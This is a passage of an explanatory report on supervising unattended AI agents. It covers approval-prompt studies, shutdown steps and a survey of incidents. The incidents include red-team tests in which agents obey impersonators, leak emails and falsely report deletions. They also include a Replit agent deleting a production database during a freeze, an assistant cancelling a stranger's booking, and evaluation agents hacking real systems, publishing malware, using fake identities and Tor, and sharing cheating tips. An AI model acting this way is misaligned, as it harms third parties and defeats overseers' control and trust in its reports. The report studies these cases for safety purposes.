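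Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some support for this. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. A group of calls that monitored systems during heartbeat checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Claude's ratings are estimates, though. An empty run also isn't completely safe, because an agent with nothing to do can still invent a task, as the extra wrong actions in *PM-Bench* suggest.

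### How closely people supervise agents

The same study, published in February, looked at how people supervise Claude Code. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

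This is less reassuring for unattended runs, because a developer who runs an agent overnight can leave automatic approval on but can't interrupt the agent while asleep.

Anthropic also found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studied real coding sessions, found that agents did this much less often. Users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts, so most correction happened after the agent had responded. In an overnight run, that correction would come hours later.

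Newer data suggests that people rarely refuse Claude Code's requests for permission. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

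An experiment Anthropic described in August is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have helped very little.

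The testers might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product works. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), who don't have that interest, found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices did this more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative, and "at least one type" is an easy threshold to meet, but it seems that developers who review code carefully can still approve prompts carelessly.

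### More prompts or fewer

The argument for fewer permission prompts is that people stop reading them, and an experiment now supports NIST's warning about this consent fatigue. Prompts are more disruptive in unattended runs, where each one can delay the work until morning. People also bypass them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

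The argument against reducing prompts is that safety then depends more on the judgement of models. Auto mode still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. It also missed 7% of synthetic attacks in a separate test, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, largely because auto mode didn't monitor file edits.

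An agent's own restraint can also depend on small details. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, removing one sentence about getting the user's consent raised Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

People do seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though part of the difference must be that a plan gives them more to disagree with. Even when people consider a decision carefully, the agent may still influence it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an agent that was secretly assigned an option to favour. They chose that option 86% of the time. The bookkeeper's approval page should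 therefore show her the invoice and the order as well as the agent's recommendation.

The Digital Transformation Agency distinguishes three kinds of oversight: approval before sensitive actions such as payments, live supervision by someone who can pause the agent, and later audits of a sample of its work. Live supervision isn't possible overnight, but the wholesaler could require approval before releasing any payment and audit a sample of routine drafts each week. The bookkeeper would then have a few requests to decide on each day instead of dozens, so she would be more likely to read each one.

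An automatic check also needs a rule for when it keeps blocking actions. Claude Code returns to manual approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. At 2 a.m. nobody is there to approve anything, so the run should stop and wait. That delays some invoices, but it is much safer than letting the agent continue without the check.

### Stopping the agent completely

Turning off the computer doesn't reliably stop an always-on agent, because a schedule saved on Cloudflare can still restart it months later. To stop it, the wholesaler has to deal with everything that could restart the agent or act on its behalf.

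| Step | What the wholesaler does | What stays active if it misses this step |
|---|---|---|
| Disable triggers | Turns off the email webhook, schedules, heartbeats and any token that lets other programs start the agent | New emails and old reminders start new runs |
| Clear queued events | Cancels waiting events, paused approvals and unsent messages | The worker starts runs for old invoices, or a late approval resumes a payment |
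| End current runs | Stops the harness, the code in the sandbox and any agents it has called | Work already in progress continues |
| Revoke credentials | Cancels access tokens, refresh tokens, API keys and the mailbox login | A forgotten copy of the agent, or a thief with its key, can still get in |
| Review commitments | Lists drafts, scheduled payments, orders and promises in sent emails | The bank makes Friday's payment, or a supplier delivers goods that nobody wants |

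The order of the steps matters because if the firm ends the current run first, an email that arrives a minute later can start another. In an emergency, though, it makes sense to revoke the credentials first, because this blocks new harm in the accounting system whatever the agent is doing. But some services accept an access token until it expires, so a one-hour token might work for up to an hour after the firm cancels the refresh token.

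The cancelled events include real invoices, so the bookkeeper needs a list of them to process by hand. The firm should also keep the session log, since it may be the only record of what the agent promised. Some commitments can't be cancelled by changing the agent. A person has to call the bank to cancel a scheduled payment, or email a supplier to cancel an order the supplier has accepted.

Once all this is done, someone can send a test invoice to the mailbox and check the next day that no run has started, no draft has appeared and no service has recorded a login by the agent.

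## Cases in which agents acted outside their intended scope

Most documented cases come from tests, and a few from ordinary use. They differ a lot in how much harm the agent did and how long it took anyone to notice.

### Agents of Chaos

In early 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven main cases, most of them failures by the agents, and five further attempts that largely didn't work.

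Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with persistent memory, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and a shell with no restrictions on commands. It could also rewrite its own instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who controlled it, and the other researchers could only send it messages. But only text in its instructions identified its owner, and its tools worked the same way no matter who made a request.

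The agents complied with most requests from people who had no connection to the owner, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. They listed and transferred files and ran commands. One researcher claimed to be short of time and asked an agent called Ash for a table of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, mostly unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine emails between other people.

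Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted an invented owner's Social Security number and bank account number. It refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when a researcher asked for the emails themselves, it sent them with both numbers included. Jarvis should have refused both requests because the person asking had no right to the mailbox, but its refusal seems to have depended on how the request was worded.

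One researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash by changing their Discord display name to match the owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash detected that the account's permanent user ID was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt, and Ash accepted the name. It followed the researcher's instructions to delete its memory and configuration files, change its own name and reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's user ID to the agent's instructions. Having the harness check the ID before the model receives the message would be safer still.

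Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document online, and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. This attack is worse than the fraudster's false note in the invoice example, because the attacker could change the instructions at any time without contacting the agent.

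### False reports of success

The agents also claimed to have done things they hadn't. In one case, a researcher emailed Ash a fictional password, asked it to keep the password secret and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually proposed resetting its whole email account, and the researcher, who wasn't its owner, approved this twice. Ash wiped the email software's settings from its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. But the message was still there when the owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website. The reset had cut off Ash's own access to email, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand.

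In another case, Ash published a post that named six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, Ash removed the names from its memory files and said the record was gone, although the current session still contained the whole conversation. Under further pressure, it agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but replied again whenever someone new wrote to it. Ash had no way to mute messages, so it couldn't have kept this promise.

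A researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they kept doing so for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, less than OpenClaw's own estimate for a single heartbeat with a full conversation history. More troublingly, when the agent Ash was asked to monitor a file, it started two background scripts that would run forever and announced that the setup was complete. To stop Ash later, its owner would have to know that these scripts existed.

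If the invoice agent reports six new drafts, the bookkeeper should check the number in the accounting system instead of relying on the report.

### Requests the agents refused

The agents resisted many of the more obvious attacks. One researcher tried fake system commands, official-looking tags, an encoded message and an image with written instructions, and the agent rejected them all, including more than 14 variations of the tags. An agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher explained that it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had already disclosed private emails, refused to alter them directly on the disk, although it shared storage with the email server.

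Two agents, Doug and Mira, received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that a thief had taken over his accounts. Both disbelieved the email and sought confirmation from the owner's Discord account, which a thief would have controlled if the story had been true. The agents were right, but their check couldn't have detected a real theft. In another case, Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira that the requests resembled social engineering (manipulating someone into giving access), and Mira said it would stop complying with them.

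The agents seem to have been better at recognising apparent attacks than at checking whether an ordinary request came from someone authorised to make it. A fraudster who writes to the wholesaler posing as a polite supplier would therefore be more likely to succeed than one whose message looks like an attack.

One refusal doesn't show that an agent is safe from a particular attack. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner of the agent Ash before one succeeded by opening a new channel. No agent broke out of its virtual machine in the eleven main cases, so stronger isolation would have made little difference. The harm came through the email, chat and files that the agents were meant to use.

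### A deleted database and a gym waitlist

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people write and run software in a web browser. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should make no changes without his permission. The agent deleted the app's production database anyway. According to Lemkin's posts on X, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it with Replit's rollback feature.

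The freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and the agent was still technically able to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development and production databases, which protects real records even if an agent ignores a freeze. Lemkin was working with the agent at the time, so he found out about the deletion quickly.

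Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports a smaller case from ordinary use. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit. When the man asked it to move him up a waitlist, it found that the system let users cancel other people's reservations, and it removed a stranger from the list.

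The man presumably had no right to cancel someone else's place, so he couldn't have delegated that right to his assistant. Under the intersection rule, the action should have failed for two reasons: it was outside the principal's rights, and the booking system should have blocked it. The system checked neither. A person might have found the same flaw, but few would search a gym's software for weaknesses to get into a class.

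### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

According to OpenAI, several of its models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, gained internet access and got into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

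The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. In its prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines of Anthropic's partner, Irregular, were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also contained no limits on where the model could look.

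Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company with the same name as a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, it found and attacked the real website. It obtained passwords and keys and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

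In another run, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told a fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, a public library of Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it first tried to get a phone number and money to pay for one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package stole credentials from that company, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems.

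Early in this run, the model noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that the internet was not real, partly because the year on the computers was 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.

In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the computer it had reached was unrelated to the exercise.

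Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting its review, but the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic says checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the runs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

OpenAI had a very similar case with the same partner. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident on 4 August. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), a fictional target again shared its name with a real domain, the test was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model exploited the real website.

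### Was it the model or the test?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what people want from them). This view is partly convincing because the prompt told the models to attack something and gave them false information about the internet, and none of them appeared to be pursuing a goal of its own. A working network block would have prevented all three incidents, regardless of what the models concluded about their surroundings.

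But the false information doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 went to less than ideal lengths to publish its package. It also says that the newest model responded best, which might suggest that the problem is getting smaller. But the comparison covers only three models in three different exercises, so the result could easily be a coincidence, and Anthropic says it would need more tests to be confident.

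### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found related behaviour in an evaluation that deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do without them.

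In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The five other models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they weren't 19 separate incidents.

One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also used an online transfer service to send people files intended to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code. Another agent left public messages for others working on the same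 challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the instructions and used them.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no monitoring on the evaluation itself. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It had given the agents open internet access without detailed limits on where they could connect, so they did all this without breaking out of their sandbox.

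A mistake in some prompts made the agent think it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. This may have encouraged the behaviour, but agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering because it assumed that safety-trained models wouldn't need the instruction. AISI can't yet be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. However, a false belief that there was no internet is a less likely explanation here than in Anthropic's incidents, because these agents had internet access for their work.

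### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation, a task that needed only published information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from documents that the Australian government released on 23 November. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

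An OpenAI agent made a Medicare web portal's server run instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government described the impact as relatively minor. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had clearly refused the agent's requests and that the agent had got around the blocks.

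The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of past runs, but didn't notify the government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay after it discovered the breach to "validating and investigating the facts". The notification went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

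The Australian government's systems hadn't detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later accepted at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. He also said that the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

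In September, the government said that the agent might also have visited three other websites, where it appeared to have seen only public information. By the time of the inquiry, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public.

### Which limit failed

| Case | Environment | Credentials | Identity | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
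| Agents of Chaos | The virtual machines held | Agents had full access to a shell and a mailbox | Agents obeyed strangers and accepted a copied name | Owners learned of damage afterwards |
| Replit | Development work could reach production | The agent could delete the database | Not a factor | The freeze was only an instruction |
| Gym waitlist | Not a factor | One user could cancel another's place | Not a factor | Not reported |
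| Anthropic's evaluations | Internet open by mistake | Weak passwords and stolen keys opened real systems | Not a factor | The first incident went unnoticed from April to July |
| AISI's evaluation | Internet open on purpose, without detailed limits | Agents opened their own accounts | Agents posed as several people | An alert came on the fourth day |
| Medicare portal | The agent could reach the portal over the internet | The portal ran commands without a login | Not a factor | OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find it |

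Supervision was weak in nearly every case, but better supervision would have helped more in some cases than in others. Someone watching AISI's evaluation live would have had three days to stop it. In the Replit case, the agent's access to the database mattered more than live supervision, because a deletion can finish before a person has time to react.

In several cases, the agent's own limits failed but a check on the receiving side reduced the harm. PyPI's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's package, and the GitHub maintainer rejected the malicious code. The Medicare portal, the gym and the companies with weak passwords had no equivalent protection, and the companies had no reason to expect an attack from someone else's safety test.

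### Why the cases give no failure rate

AISI's figures work out to unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of runs, and Anthropic's to break-ins in about 0.004%. The first rate is roughly 1,900 times the second, although Mythos 5 was involved in both. The tests probably explain more of this difference than the models do. AISI gave every agent open internet access, while Anthropic reviewed all the runs in which a model could have obtained it, including many in which the model may never have come close to doing so. AISI also counted attempts to deceive people, not just successful break-ins. Its runs weren't independent either, since later agents reused accounts left by earlier ones.

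Neither rate would apply to the invoice agent. Anthropic and AISI instructed their models to break into computers and removed filters that customers normally get. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, which is plausible, but it has an interest in saying so. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents everyday tools, but encouraged twenty experts to attack the agents. The researchers say they wanted to show that the weaknesses exist, not to estimate how often agents fail, and they didn't document every unsuccessful attack.

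Whether an incident becomes public also depends on whether anyone looks for it and chooses to disclose it. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents, and most of these incidents aren't publicly known in any detail. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. Few firms that use agents could afford a similar review, so their incidents are more likely to go unnoticed.

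A company that knows of an incident may not disclose it. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in evaluations. In its statement, OpenAI didn't say when it had learned of this, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. The incidents that do become public may also be unusually dramatic, because minor errors, such as filing an invoice under the wrong supplier, don't make the news.

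Public records also don't give the total number of runs in ordinary use across different companies' agents, or even a common definition of a run. Without that total, the incident rate is unknown. Ten known incidents would be a rate of 0.001% if they came from a million runs and 0.000001% if they came from a billion.

A firm can, however, estimate a rate for its own agent. If the wholesaler's agent does six runs a day, the bookkeeper could check every run for 50 days against the accounting system and the list of sent emails. If she found no out-of-scope actions in those 300 runs, the true rate would probably be below 1%, since at a rate of 1% she would find none only about 5% of the time. This assumes that the runs are independent, and she would have to repeat the check after any change of model, tools or permissions. She also couldn't infer from the result how the agent would respond to a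 fraudster who hadn't written to it yet.
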